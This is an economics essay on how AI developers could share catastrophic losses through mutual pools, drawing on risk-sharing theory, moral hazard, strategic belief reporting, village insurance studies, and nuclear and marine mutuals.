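When members disagree, fixed weights can rule out bets that they would all prefer. In the cake example, Alice and Bob each expected 27 from giving the whole cake to whoever guessed its colour. A robot that fixed Alice's weight between one third and two thirds would always split the cake, giving each of them only 20. With a weight outside that range, it would always give the whole cake to the same person. Critch and Russell prove that every fixed-weight policy leaves at least one of the two worse off than the bet does.

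The members chose the whole plan before the incident, so their values don't change when the weights shift. But someone who started watching afterwards would see the pool's priorities change for no obvious reason. Critch and Russell show that the plan is also the best plan for an imaginary decision-maker who is unsure which of two worlds is real, one for each member. In each member's world, that member's beliefs are true and only that member's utility counts. The starting weights are the decision-maker's initial probabilities for the two worlds, which it updates by Bayes's rule. So a single maximiser can represent the pair, but only if it treats evidence about the facts as evidence about whose interests matter.

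For members who share money, the shifting weights are equivalent to the side bets described earlier, placed on the incident. They don't stop an equal-cautiousness pool from acting as one ordinary maximiser, and they remove the earlier discrepancy between averaging before and after an update. Two regulators who put the chance of a flaw at 1% and 20% reached 54% after a worrying test if they averaged first, but 40% if they updated first. The second regulator had considered that test result about 2.6 times as likely as the first had. If they update first and then give the second regulator's estimate 2.6 times the weight of the first's, the average is also 54%.

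With exponential utility, the new weights change only how the members divide the money. Suppose A and C formed their own pool, and A thought the incident had a 10% chance of happening while C thought it had a 50% chance. A would end up about $6.3 billion worse off after the incident than after a quiet year, but the pair's risk tolerance would be $14 billion in both cases.

Outside the equal-cautiousness class, the incident changes the pool's attitude to risk. Suppose the earlier pool, with one logarithmic and one square-root member, has to choose between a sure $100 billion and an even chance of $225 billion or $36 billion. The logarithmic member gave the incident a 50% probability, and the other member gave it 10%.

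| What has happened | Logarithmic member's part of a sure $100 billion | Pool's risk tolerance | Sure amount the pool thinks as good as the gamble | Pool's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | $50 billion | $150 billion | $103.1 billion | Accept |
| No incident | $32.3 billion | $167.7 billion | $106.1 billion | Accept |
| Incident | $93.1 billion | $106.9 billion | $92.4 billion | Reject |

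The pool rejects the gamble because the more risk-averse member has won a bet and now owns most of the money. The incident provides no evidence about the gamble, and both members still agree on its odds.

Years without an incident shift weight towards the more optimistic members. Suppose two members start with equal weight, one gives an incident a 2% chance each year, the other gives it 10%, and neither revises its estimate. After ten years without an incident, the optimist has about 2.3 times the pessimist's weight. In a pool with logarithmic utility, whose belief is a weighted average of its members' beliefs, the optimist then has the most influence after a long run of good luck, which may be when the pool is deciding about its most powerful systems. One incident would then leave the pessimist with about twice the optimist's weight.

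The result assumes that the members know each other's beliefs and still disagree. This is unrealistic if B has seen near misses that A hasn't, because A should then learn from B instead of betting against it. Critch suggests that A might give up some weight in return for B's information, but he leaves designing such a trade to later work.

Critch and Russell add the condition that members must still be willing to honour the contract after events have settled its bets. A member whose weight has just fallen may do better by leaving. This condition matters more for a pool of rivals.

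### When a member would rather leave

*Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment* (Kocherlakota, 1996) studies agreements that no court will enforce. In its model, a member can leave at any time and bear its own risks from then on. An efficient agreement keeps the members' weights fixed as long as everyone prefers to stay. When a member's circumstances change so that it would gain by leaving, the others raise its weight just enough to keep it, and the new weights hold until someone else would rather leave.

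A developer that pulls ahead of its rivals fits this model well. Suppose A, B and C each have a 2% chance every year of causing a $20 billion loss, and no two losses happen in the same year. In the pool, A pays 50% of any loss, B 30% and C 20%. A then has a 6% chance each year of paying $10 billion, which is as bad for it as a certain cost of $981 million. Alone, it would have a 2% chance of paying $20 billion, which is as bad as a certain cost of $1.20 billion. Membership is therefore worth about $220 million a year to A.

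Now suppose A finds better safety methods that halve its own chance of causing a loss, and keeps them to itself. Its cost in the pool falls to $824 million a year, but its cost outside the pool falls further, to $619 million. A will leave unless B and C pay it at least $205 million a year. Paying is worthwhile for them because losing A would raise their combined cost by about $1.45 billion a year. The minimum payment corresponds to a rise of about 4% in A's weight.

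With exponential utility, this payment doesn't affect what the pool chooses, but with logarithmic utility and different beliefs, it would. In the opening example, the members' weights were 1, 2 and 3, their estimates were 6%, 3% and 2%, and the pool would pay up to $1.23 billion for testing. If C, the least worried member, pulled ahead and its weight doubled because it had become harder to replace, the pool's belief would fall from 3% to about 2.7% and its limit to $1.10 billion.

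A can also exaggerate how well it would do alone. Critch lists this among the problems his result does not solve. If A claimed its chance of causing a loss was 0.5% instead of 1%, and the others believed it, A could demand about $430 million a year.

A member is much harder to keep after a disaster than between disasters. Before A pulled ahead, membership was worth about $220 million a year to it, a present value of $4.4 billion at a 5% discount rate. But A's half of a $20 billion loss is $10 billion, so if nobody could make it pay, A would do better to leave and face its own risks. The $205 million figure above therefore applies only if A cannot leave once a loss has occurred.

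In Kocherlakota's model, sufficiently patient members can sustain full sharing without a court, because each values the help it will receive later. This kind of agreement suits catastrophes poorly, since a member may wait decades to receive help and must be willing to pay an enormous sum in the meantime. A developer pool would need some outside support, such as advance deposits from members or a law that makes membership compulsory. Friedman's statute would be such a law, since a firm could escape its share only by leaving the industry or the country.

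### Hidden actions

Sharing a loss also weakens each member's reason to prevent it. Suppose A can take a precaution that costs $1.2 billion and cuts the chance of a $4 billion loss from 60% to 10%, so the expected loss falls by $2 billion. Given its risk tolerance, the pool would pay up to $2.06 billion for the precaution. A bears half of any loss, so the precaution is worth only $1.03 billion to A, and A will not take it if it has to pay the full $1.2 billion itself.

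If everyone could see what A did, the members would split the $1.2 billion in the same proportions as the loss, A would pay $600 million, and all three would gain. But if A can keep the money and claim to have been careful, the others won't pay.

The members can instead make A bear more of the losses it causes. A will take the precaution if its share of the loss rises from the efficient 50% to at least 58%. Sharing the risk less efficiently costs the members about $1 million, but the precaution brings a net gain of about $860 million.

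The cost is larger when the loss is catastrophic and the member tolerates less risk. Suppose C can spend $1.2 billion to cut the chance of a $20 billion loss from 15% to 5%. This reduces the expected loss by $2 billion, and the pool would pay up to $2.94 billion for it. C bears only 20% of the loss, so the precaution is worth $588 million to C. C would have to bear 33% of the loss for the precaution to be worth $1.2 billion to it. The members would then carry about $133 million of unnecessary risk cost, which is much less than the precaution is worth to the pool.

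The economist Bengt Holmström derived the general rule for a similar problem in *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979). Someone with the utility function v hires an agent with the utility function u, who receives s out of a total x. Borch's condition would keep the ratio of their marginal utilities constant. When the agent's effort a is hidden, the best contract instead satisfies

v′(x − s)/u′(s) = λ + μ fₐ(x | a)/f(x | a),

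where f is the probability density of each total given the agent's effort and fₐ is the rate at which more effort raises that density. The last fraction is high for results that suggest care and low for results that suggest carelessness. The contract should therefore pay the agent more after the first kind of result and less after the second, even though a constant ratio would share the risk better.

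If three developers share a system with a common flaw, and each can make it safer, each will take every worthwhile precaution only if it bears the full cost of any extra loss. Their shares would then have to add up to 300%. Holmström showed in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) that members who divide exactly what they jointly produce cannot in general all have the right incentives, but that an outsider can help by taking the difference between what they produce and what they receive. Developers could agree to pay heavy penalties to a government or a public safety fund after any disaster, on top of the loss itself, but this would give them a strong common interest in hiding small failures.

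Side bets can reward a member for letting a disaster happen. A, B and C's bets depended on whether the flaw existed, so C would still lose by letting the flaw cause damage. But if the contract listed only what each member owed after a $20 billion loss, C would be about $4.3 billion better off with the disaster than without it, and would have a reason to skip a test that might prevent it. A pool that allows bets therefore has to tie them to something its members can't influence.

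Hidden actions undermine the single-maximiser model, and no choice of utility function can fix this. The pool's utility function is built as if the way the total is divided can't affect its size. When actions are hidden, the division affects the total because it determines who takes precautions. An analyst using the pool's utility function would predict that A and C both take their precautions, but under efficient sharing neither would.

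If a mutual could verify C's precaution, the members could share the precaution's cost and return C's part of the loss to 20%, and the pool could again be modelled as one maximiser. In the example, they should be willing to pay up to $133 million for that verification. The reviews of one another's incidents that Trout, Kvist and Dattani propose would help less, because they mostly reveal what a developer did only after something has gone wrong. A developer may also have good commercial reasons to keep rivals away from its systems, so the mutual might need inspectors who work for none of its members.

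### Hidden beliefs

The efficient formulas take the members' beliefs as inputs, but each member has to report its own. *Equilibrium in Risk-Sharing Games* (Anthropelos and Kardaras, 2014) studies members with exponential utility who agree to use the efficient sharing formula but choose which beliefs to report. Their losses are known, but nobody can prove that a member has misstated its beliefs, because beliefs are a matter of opinion.

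They find that a member who trades never reports its true beliefs in equilibrium. It overstates the probability of states in which the contract makes it pay and understates the probability of states in which the contract pays it. This shifts prices in its favour but reduces how much risk the members share.

Applying their equations to two of the developers shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose A and C form a pool, only C uses the software that may be flawed, C would lose $20 billion if it is, and each privately puts the chance of a flaw at 3%.

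| | Honest reports | Strategic reports |
|---|---|---|
| A's reported chance of the flaw | 3% | 27% |
| C's reported chance of the flaw | 3% | 1.8% |
| A's net payment to C if the flaw exists | $12.7 billion | $3.5 billion |
| C's payment to A if it does not | $1.6 billion | $2.2 billion |
| A's gain from the pool | $0.7 billion | $2.0 billion |
| C's gain from the pool | $4.8 billion | $1.7 billion |

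C pays more for much less cover, and a third of the total gain disappears. An analyst who combined the members' reports using the formula for members with exponential utility would put the pool's belief at 13%, although both members think the chance is 3%. Members who publicly disagree about a risk may therefore be bargaining.

In any such equilibrium, a member never agrees to pay out more than the other members' combined risk tolerance. In the table, this caps A's payment at $4 billion. In the full pool of A, B and C, it would cap A's payment at $10 billion, ruling out the $10.8 billion side bet. Anthropelos and Kardaras also show that, when two members trade, a sufficiently risk-tolerant one always does better by reporting strategically than by reporting honestly, as A does here. A risk-tolerant developer or investor may therefore prefer a small pool in which it can influence the price.

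In equilibrium, the beliefs members report can't be arbitrarily far from their true ones, and there is no event whose probability they all overstate. An equilibrium exists for any number of members, but Anthropelos and Kardaras could prove uniqueness only for two, so with three developers an analyst can't be sure that the equations predict a single outcome.

### Paying for honest estimates

Trout would use a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum to price his government indemnity. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts how the others will answer. The method rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted.

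For example, suppose 30% of experts say that the chance of a disaster is above 5%, but the experts' average prediction was that only 15% would say so. That answer scores the logarithm of 30/15, or about +0.69. The other answer scores about −0.19, because 70% gave it and the experts had predicted 85%. People tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think, so each expects their own view to be more common than the group as a whole predicts. An honest answer therefore has the best expected score, as long as the respondent thinks enough others will be honest too.

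This method suits catastrophes because it can assess answers without observing the outcome. An ordinary scoring rule would have to wait for the event, which might leave no one alive to be paid.

Developers would still want to understate the danger, because higher estimates mean higher fees. Suppose the government based its fee on the plain average of 100 estimates, and a training run had a 6% chance of causing a $1,000 billion loss. One developer could cut its own fee by about $600 million by reporting zero instead of 6%. Trout suggests raising the reward for good answers enough to outweigh this saving, which would be very expensive in the example.

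His other, more practical suggestion is that the government leave out a developer's own answer when it calculates that developer's fee. Developers could then lower their fees only by colluding, and each would have a reason to break the deal to raise its rivals' fees. That incentive may be too strong, because a developer that can raise its rivals' fees has a motive to exaggerate the danger. Trout would also make sure most respondents were independent experts, fine developers that colluded, reward whistleblowers and ban participants from polling the experts just before the survey. He thinks the available studies are consistent with the theory but that the method needs more tests.

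Even a perfect survey would give an analyst only the members' own estimates. To work out the pool's belief, the analyst would still need the members' risk tolerances and their contract.

### Choosing a division without a planner

Members who know each other's beliefs may still fail to agree on an efficient division. *Full Subgame-Perfect Implementation of Optimal Risk Sharing on an Infinite Menu* (Ogaku, 2025) adapts a procedure by Echenique and Núñez that lets them reach one without a planner. With two members, the first posts a price for every possible division of the loss, and these prices must average zero. The second then chooses a division and pays its price, which may be negative.

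Suppose A and C can divide a pool in two ways. The first division is worth $4 billion to A and $1 billion to C, and the second is worth $2 billion to A and $5 billion to C. A offers to pay C $2 billion if C chooses the first, and charges C $2 billion for choosing the second. C then gets $3 billion either way, while A gets $2 billion from the first and $4 billion from the second. A therefore wants C to choose the second, which also has the higher total value. C is indifferent at these prices, but A could charge slightly less for the second so that C prefers it.

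Ogaku proves that every equilibrium of this procedure produces a division with the highest total value, and that every such division results from some equilibrium. The proof extends to any number of members, who post prices in turn until the last one chooses. It also covers members who disagree about the probabilities, or who each consider a range of probabilities.

The member who goes first takes all the surplus above the menu's average value. In the example, the best division is worth $7 billion in total and the average is $6 billion, so A gets the extra $1 billion. To share it, the members can bid beforehand for the right to go first. Each would bid $500 million, the winner would pay this to the other, and both would end up with $3.5 billion.

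The result assumes that a sure payment is worth its face value to every member, however rich or poor the member is. This holds for exponential utility but not for logarithmic utility. The result also assumes that members commit to the procedure in advance, so the procedure can't hold a pool together if a member can leave.

Ogaku's main menu also leaves out some of the bets that A, B and C would make, because each member must pay between nothing and the whole loss. A could not pay $20.8 billion, and C could not profit from the disaster. But this restriction does little to spread the risk. With estimates of 1%, 5% and 20%, the best division of a $20 billion loss on this menu has A pay $18.7 billion, B $1.3 billion and C nothing. C would pay the others a fee beforehand for this protection.

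Above all, the procedure requires everyone to know everyone else's beliefs and attitudes to risk, so it doesn't solve the problem of hidden beliefs. Suppose the second division is worth $5 billion to C, but A thinks it is worth $9 billion. A would then price the two divisions at −$4 billion and +$4 billion. C would choose the first, and the total value would fall from $7 billion to $5 billion. C would get $5 billion instead of $3 billion, so it would have a reason to encourage A's mistake.

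## How real groups and risk pools compare with the model

Few real groups have calculated an efficient division of risk, but habit, bargaining or long acquaintance might bring them close to one. Researchers have tested whether groups share risk efficiently much more often than whether they choose like a single expected-utility maximiser. A group can do well on one test and badly on the other, so evidence of efficient sharing doesn't show that the group's choices are consistent.

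### Pairs in the laboratory

Many people prefer a sure £3,000 to an 80% chance of £4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of £4,000 to a 25% chance of £3,000. No expected-utility maximiser could make both choices. The second comparison divides both probabilities by four. If we set the utility of winning nothing to zero, this also divides both expected utilities by four, so their order can't change. Economists call this pattern a common-ratio inconsistency.

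Bone, Hey and Suckling (1999), in *Are Groups More (or Less) Consistent Than Individuals?*, looked for a taste for certainty in the choices that pairs of people agreed on. The pairs were inconsistent in almost the same way as individuals. With one exception, the study also found no sign that taking part in a group made individuals more consistent. A pool with the same taste for certainty might pay far more to cut the chance of a catastrophe from 1% to zero than from 21% to 20%, although both cuts add the same amount to its expected utility.

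This result challenges Wilson's assumption that each member maximises expected utility. His theory does not imply that a pool of inconsistent members will be consistent.

*Group decision rules and group rationality under risk* (2016) separates the effect of discussion from that of the voting rule. Discussion led to more rational choices in tasks with a demonstrably correct answer, such as noticing that one lottery is better than another in every respect. It had no effect in tasks that depend on taste, including the standard tests of expected utility. Discussion in a safety committee might therefore correct a member's arithmetic without making the committee any more consistent about risk.

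Bone and colleagues' 23 pairs also had to record how they would divide the twelve gambles each pair chose. All but one pair split every gamble equally. An equal split is efficient only if the partners are equally risk-averse, which is unlikely for so many pairs.

To find out why they did this, Bone and colleagues ran a new experiment with 120 University of York students, described in *A Simple Risk-Sharing Experiment* (2000). Each student first divided £20 between two outcomes, drawing a green ball (a two-thirds chance) and drawing a red one (a one-third chance). A cautious student might put £12 on green and £8 on red, and a bolder one £17 and £3. The computer then paired the students and gave each pair a joint gamble that was the sum of their choices, without telling them where the figures came from. This pair would have £29 to share on green and £11 on red.

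The design guarantees that an efficient division exists, because each partner can take back what they chose alone. At their own best choices, both partners value an extra pound on red twice as much as an extra pound on green, so the division meets Borch's condition. An equal split would give each partner £14.50 or £5.50, which is too risky for one and too safe for the other.

The pairs faced one of three tasks. The table leaves out two pairs whose computer program crashed.

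| What the pair had to settle | Pairs | Division better, or possibly better, for both than an equal split | Equal split of the gamble | Worse than that for at least one partner | Partners with identical choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between the efficient division and an equal split | 13 | 11 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Find any division, with an equal split if they failed to agree | 22 | 12 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
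| Choose between the gamble and a sure £20, and divide the one they chose | 23 | 4 | 10 | 7 | 2 |

Most pairs improved on an equal split when they only had to divide the money, and many did so without guidance. Only four of 23 did so when they also had to choose what to divide. Wilson's theory is about groups that do both, so the pairs were furthest from the model in the task most like a real pool's.

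The seven pairs in the last row of the "worse" column took the sure £20 and split it equally, so they also chose the wrong project. To see how this can happen, suppose the bold and cautious students above have exponential utility functions that fit their first choices.

| Option | Worth to the bold student | Worth to the cautious student |
|---|---|---|
| Sure £20, split equally | £10.00 | £10.00 |
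| Gamble, split equally | £11.04 | £9.81 |
| Gamble, divided efficiently | £11.19 | £10.34 |

If the two students assume an equal split, the bold one wants the gamble and the cautious one wants the sure sum. If they divide the gamble efficiently, both want it. An analyst who used the pair's group utility function would predict that they take the gamble, and could be wrong simply because the students never considered an unequal split.

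Bone and colleagues read the messages that partners sent each other and found little sign that fairness held them back. One student offered an equal split because "fair is fair", but dropped the idea when their partner asked for "a guaranteed 5 quid". Bone and colleagues think people most likely chose equal shares because they are simple, which helps when there is already another choice to make, though they admit that the messages contain little direct evidence for this.

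The York students had just thought carefully about their own attitudes to risk, which may have made them better at sharing than most people. In the earlier experiment, nobody prompted the pairs to do this, they negotiated face to face, and almost all split equally. The stakes were also small. In the example above, dividing the gamble equally costs the two students about 68p between them, or 3% of its value. Companies with billions at stake can hire someone to work out a better division, but they also have to settle far more at once than which of two gambles to take. A mutual could have less to settle at once if it fixed its sharing rule when it was founded and compared safety programmes afterwards.

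### Households in Indian villages

If a village shares its risks efficiently, a household's consumption depends on how much the whole village has to consume, and the household's own bad harvest or illness makes no further difference. *Risk and Insurance in Village India* (Townsend, 1994) tests this version of the mutuality principle with data on 40 households in each of three villages from 1975 to 1984. The test captures the combined effect of gifts, loans, stored grain and bullock sales on consumption, without separating them.

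Townsend estimates how much a household's consumption moves, relative to the village average, when its income changes by one rupee. The estimate would be zero under full insurance and one if households bore every loss themselves. For total income and crop profits, his main estimates are at most 0.14, with a median of 0.05. At the median, a household that lost 100 rupees would cut its consumption by about 5 rupees relative to the village average. For wages and for profits from trade and livestock, the median is 0.11 and the highest estimate is 0.50.

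Townsend rejects full insurance statistically but calls it a surprisingly good benchmark. Borrowing alone would probably not have protected the households so well, because village interest rates ran from 18% to 60%. A family that borrowed at 18% to spread a single loss of 100 rupees over all future years would have to cut its consumption by about 15 rupees a year.

Some families had much less protection than the averages suggest. In one village, Aurepalle, a loss of 100 rupees cut consumption by about 36 rupees in landless households and by 4 in farming households. The landless households' consumption also moved much less with the village average. Townsend takes this as a sign that they were more risk-averse, since an efficient pool gives such members less of the common risk. It could equally mean that they were partly outside the pool, because the consumption of households that share little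 with their neighbours would also depend more on their own gains and losses than on the village's.

The results depend on how researchers measure consumption. An alternative measure by Martin Ravallion and Shubham Chaudhuri tracks income much more closely. Townsend objects that their calculation starts from income, so he would expect some connection between the two. Errors in recording income could also make households look better insured than they were, although his tests found few significant errors.

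The bigger limitation for catastrophic risk is the ten-year period the data cover. Serious droughts struck just before and just after it, and Townsend acknowledges that the data cannot show whether villagers were insured against events that rarely or never occurred during that time. The villages also had advantages that few groups of companies share. Many families had lived side by side for generations, knew a good deal about one another's work and harvests, and had local ways of enforcing agreements.

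### Why different attitudes to risk can distort the test

Most tests of efficient risk sharing assume that all households are equally risk-averse. *Testing Efficient Risk Sharing with Heterogeneous Risk Preferences* (Mazzocco and Saini, 2008) shows that this assumption can make an efficient pool look inefficient.

Suppose two households share risk perfectly, and the bolder one has three times the other's risk tolerance. The bolder household also grows riskier crops, so in a bad year its income falls by 80 rupees and the other's by 20. Borch's condition requires the bolder household to bear 75 rupees of the combined loss and the other to bear 25. In a good year, these losses become gains of the same size.

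An economist who assumes the households have the same attitude to risk expects each household's consumption to change by the average, 50 rupees. The bolder household's consumption changes by 75 rupees, and its income also varies more. If the economist runs the standard regression on these two years, the coefficient on a household's own income is 0.22 instead of zero. The economist would conclude that the bolder household was poorly insured, although it was only bearing its efficient share of the common loss.

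Mazzocco and Saini avoid this by estimating how each household's spending varies with the total spending of a pair of households. If the households share efficiently and their curves cross, so that one spends more when the pair is poor and the other spends more when it is rich, their preferences must differ. Efficient sharing also requires that both curves rise with the total and that a household's own non-labour income not affect them. Using data from the same three Indian villages, they rejected equal attitudes to risk in all three. They still rejected efficient sharing for whole villages but could not reject it within castes.

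The version that the *American Economic Review* published in 2012 contained two errors, which Shrinivas and Fafchamps (2018) identified in a comment and Mazzocco and Saini acknowledged. It reported the coefficients on village spending as if they were the coefficients on income, and it compared households with their village's average when it should have used their caste's. The article had seemed to show that the new method changed the answer completely, because the standard test apparently rejected efficient sharing in all 13 castes while the new test rejected it in few of them.

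With these errors corrected, the standard test rejects efficient sharing in five castes. Some of those rejections could be due to chance, because 13 independent tests at the 10% level have a 75% probability of producing at least one false rejection even if every caste shares perfectly. After a correction for this, the test rejects efficient sharing in only one caste, in the village of Shirapur. Its households changed their spending by about 0.48 rupees for each rupee of non-labour income.

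As Shrinivas and Fafchamps point out, households' attitudes to risk differed measurably in only eight of the castes, so the distortion could have made the standard test give a wrong result in at most one. Mazzocco and Saini's argument is still correct in principle, but it explains little about these villages. The finding that castes share risk better than whole villages still holds, although a test on a smaller group has less data with which to detect a failure. An analyst should therefore look for the group that actually shares losses, which may be smaller than the group defined by a map or a trade association.

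In *Heterogeneity and Risk Sharing in Village Economies*, Chiappori, Samphantharak and colleagues (2012) studied villages in Thailand and could not reject full insurance once they allowed people's attitudes to risk to differ. These differences were substantial but unrelated to wealth. If the same were true of companies, an analyst could not assume that the richest developer in a pool was the most willing to bear risk.

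These studies all test for efficient sharing, but none tests whether a village or caste would choose between projects as one person would. In theory, the group has a utility function if its members share efficiently and agree on the probabilities, but a regression on household consumption does not test whether they agree.

### Insurers facing a very large loss

Insurance companies are closer to the groups that Borch had in mind. Suppose two insurers each have $50 billion, and a hurricane causes $60 billion of insured damage. If all the damaged houses belong to one insurer's customers, that insurer pays $50 billion and fails, leaving $10 billion unpaid although the other insurer still has all its money. If each had held half of every risk, each would have paid $30 billion and survived.

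*Can Insurers Pay for the "Big One"?* (Cummins, Doherty and Lo, 2002) uses this idea to measure how close American property and liability insurers come to Borch's ideal. If every company held a proportional slice of the industry's risks, the industry would pay claims like a single firm until its combined money ran out. The paper estimates from the companies' 1997 accounts that the industry could have paid at least 93% of a $100 billion catastrophe and nearly 99% of a $20 billion one. A single firm with the industry's capital, more than $300 billion, could have paid both in full.

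So the loss from imperfect sharing was fairly small, but it depended on how much spare capital insurers held. With its 1991 capital, the industry could have been sure of paying only about 80% of the losses from the larger catastrophe. Even on the 1997 figures, many insurers would have failed. This test measures whether claimants are paid, not whether each insurer bore a share of the losses that matched its risk tolerance.

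Reinsurance prices fit the model less well. *The Market for Catastrophe Risk* (Froot, 2001) finds that insurers bought relatively little reinsurance against the very largest events, and that premiums were high compared with expected losses. Efficient sharing would produce the opposite pattern, because a single company can least afford to keep the largest losses. Froot compares eight explanations and finds two most convincing: too little capital flows into reinsurance, and established reinsurers have the power to keep prices up.

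Prices can be high even in an efficient pool, because a dollar is worth more after a catastrophe. But if investors around the world each took a small slice of the risk, a loss of $100 billion would barely affect any of them, and the price should be much closer to the expected loss. The premium that Reti and Weil expect investors to demand for AI catastrophe bonds suggests that AI risk would also be shared inefficiently.

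### Nuclear and marine mutuals

The clearest examples of companies paying for one another's disasters are in nuclear power and shipping. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 governs compensation for the public after a nuclear accident. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual that electricity companies founded after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, insures its members' own plants. Protection and indemnity clubs are mutuals in which shipowners insure one another against claims for harms such as oil spills, injuries and damaged cargo.

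| | Price-Anderson | NEIL | Marine clubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing rule | Private insurance pays the first $500 million for each site. Reactor owners then pay up to about $158 million per reactor, in instalments of at most about $25 million a year | Members pay premiums in advance, and the mutual can demand up to about ten times the annual premium after heavy losses | Each club pays roughly the first $10 million of a claim. The clubs share the next part, up to about $100 million, and buy joint reinsurance above that |
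| Who decides | Congress sets the rules and the nuclear regulator adjusts the sums for inflation | A board that the member companies elect | Each club's shipowner members, through a board, and the clubs together for the shared layers |
| Monitoring | Federal inspectors, with reviews by an industry body | The mutual's own engineers inspect plants | Clubs survey ships and can refuse cover |

The Price-Anderson figures date from the last inflation adjustment, in 2023, and leave out a possible 5% surcharge for legal costs. With about 95 reactors in the scheme, the owners' layer comes to roughly $15 billion. Once that layer starts paying, the owner of the failed reactor owes no more per reactor than any other owner, as the mutuality principle requires. But under Friedman's proposal for AI, the developer at fault would lose everything before the others had to pay.

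In other ways, the nuclear rule is only roughly efficient. The charge depends on how many reactors a company owns, not on its wealth or risk tolerance. That may do little harm if companies with more reactors can also bear more risk. The owners also pay nothing towards the first $500 million, and risk-sharing alone doesn't justify this layering. They make no joint decision about prevention under the Act, so they are not a pool in Wilson's sense.

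NEIL is one, because its members jointly set safety requirements and decide how much money to hold in reserve. If it charges members extra in proportion to their premiums, each bears a fixed percentage of a large loss, up to a limit. The efficient rule for A, B and C also assigns fixed percentages, but it bases them on risk tolerance, while premiums mainly reflect how much cover a plant needs and how risky it is. The two sets of percentages would match only by coincidence, or because larger companies both buy more cover and tolerate more risk.

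The marine clubs are pools within a pool, and Aase has analysed them this way. Nesting need not make sharing less efficient. Suppose A and B formed one club and C another. The clubs would split a loss 80% to 20%, in proportion to their total risk tolerances of $16 billion and $4 billion. A would then bear 62.5% of its club's share, or 50% of the whole loss, the same as in a single pool.

Real clubs depart from this because each club pays the first part of its own claims. That spreads risk less widely but gives each club a reason to inspect its own members' ships. The clubs also adjust what they charge each other according to past claims, so a club that accepts bad ships eventually pays more.

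All three arrangements make contributions compulsory, at least for members who want to keep their cover. *Voluntary Contributions to a Mutual Insurance Pool*, by Lévy-Garboua, Montmarquette and colleagues, shows why this matters, using a model in which people choose how much to pay into a pool. If everyone receives the same cover whatever they paid, the only equilibrium is no insurance, because each person would rather rely on the others. If cover depends on contributions, other equilibria become possible and sharing becomes more efficient.

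These institutions show which sharing rules companies and legislators find workable, but not whether a mutual's board chooses as one expected-utility maximiser. Testing that would require a record of the options the board accepted and rejected, and of what its members believed at the time.

### What carries over to AI developers

A developer mutual will probably start with a simple rule, such as equal shares or contributions in proportion to revenue, as students, nuclear operators and shipowners all do. An analyst should then work out how each member would vote under the mutual's actual rule. For example, an earlier calculation showed that with equal shares, A would reject a $1.6 billion testing programme that B and C supported, so no single decision-maker could represent all three.

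The small number of developers makes each share much larger. If five companies wanted a $15 billion layer like the nuclear one, each would owe $3 billion, compared with $158 million per reactor. If the catastrophe bankrupted one of the five, the others would owe $3.75 billion each, an increase of 25%, whereas losing one of 95 reactors would raise the charge for the others by only about 1%.

Rivalry makes monitoring harder too. Nuclear operators seldom win customers from one another after an accident, and they have good reason to fear that any accident will turn the public against them all. AI developers share that fear, but they may also gain customers when a rival has a disaster. An inspector who examines how a developer trains and tests its models may learn the developer's most valuable secrets, whereas a marine surveyor can examine a hull without learning much that would help a competing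 shipowner.

Marine clubs can adjust their charges because their members make many claims. A developer mutual would have almost no claims to learn from. Suppose five developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe every year. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is 61%, and it is still 36% if each developer's annual chance is 2%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence about which figure was right, although the fair premium would be twice as high at 2%. Developers could learn more from near misses, but only if they reported them honestly.

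No accident has yet required reactor owners to pay into the nuclear scheme's second layer. Its record, like the Indian data from years without a serious drought, is therefore little evidence of how members would behave after a catastrophe.

The nuclear scheme also relies on most members being unharmed when one has an accident. An owner can pay its $158 million over more than six years because its reactors are still earning money. But a government may close them all. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, Japan eventually shut down every reactor for safety checks, including those the tsunami had not touched. If a flaw in one AI model led governments to suspend similar models everywhere, developers would have to pay for the disaster just as their revenue disappeared. They would do better to deposit the money beforehand, as investors in a catastrophe bond do, than to rely on instalments.
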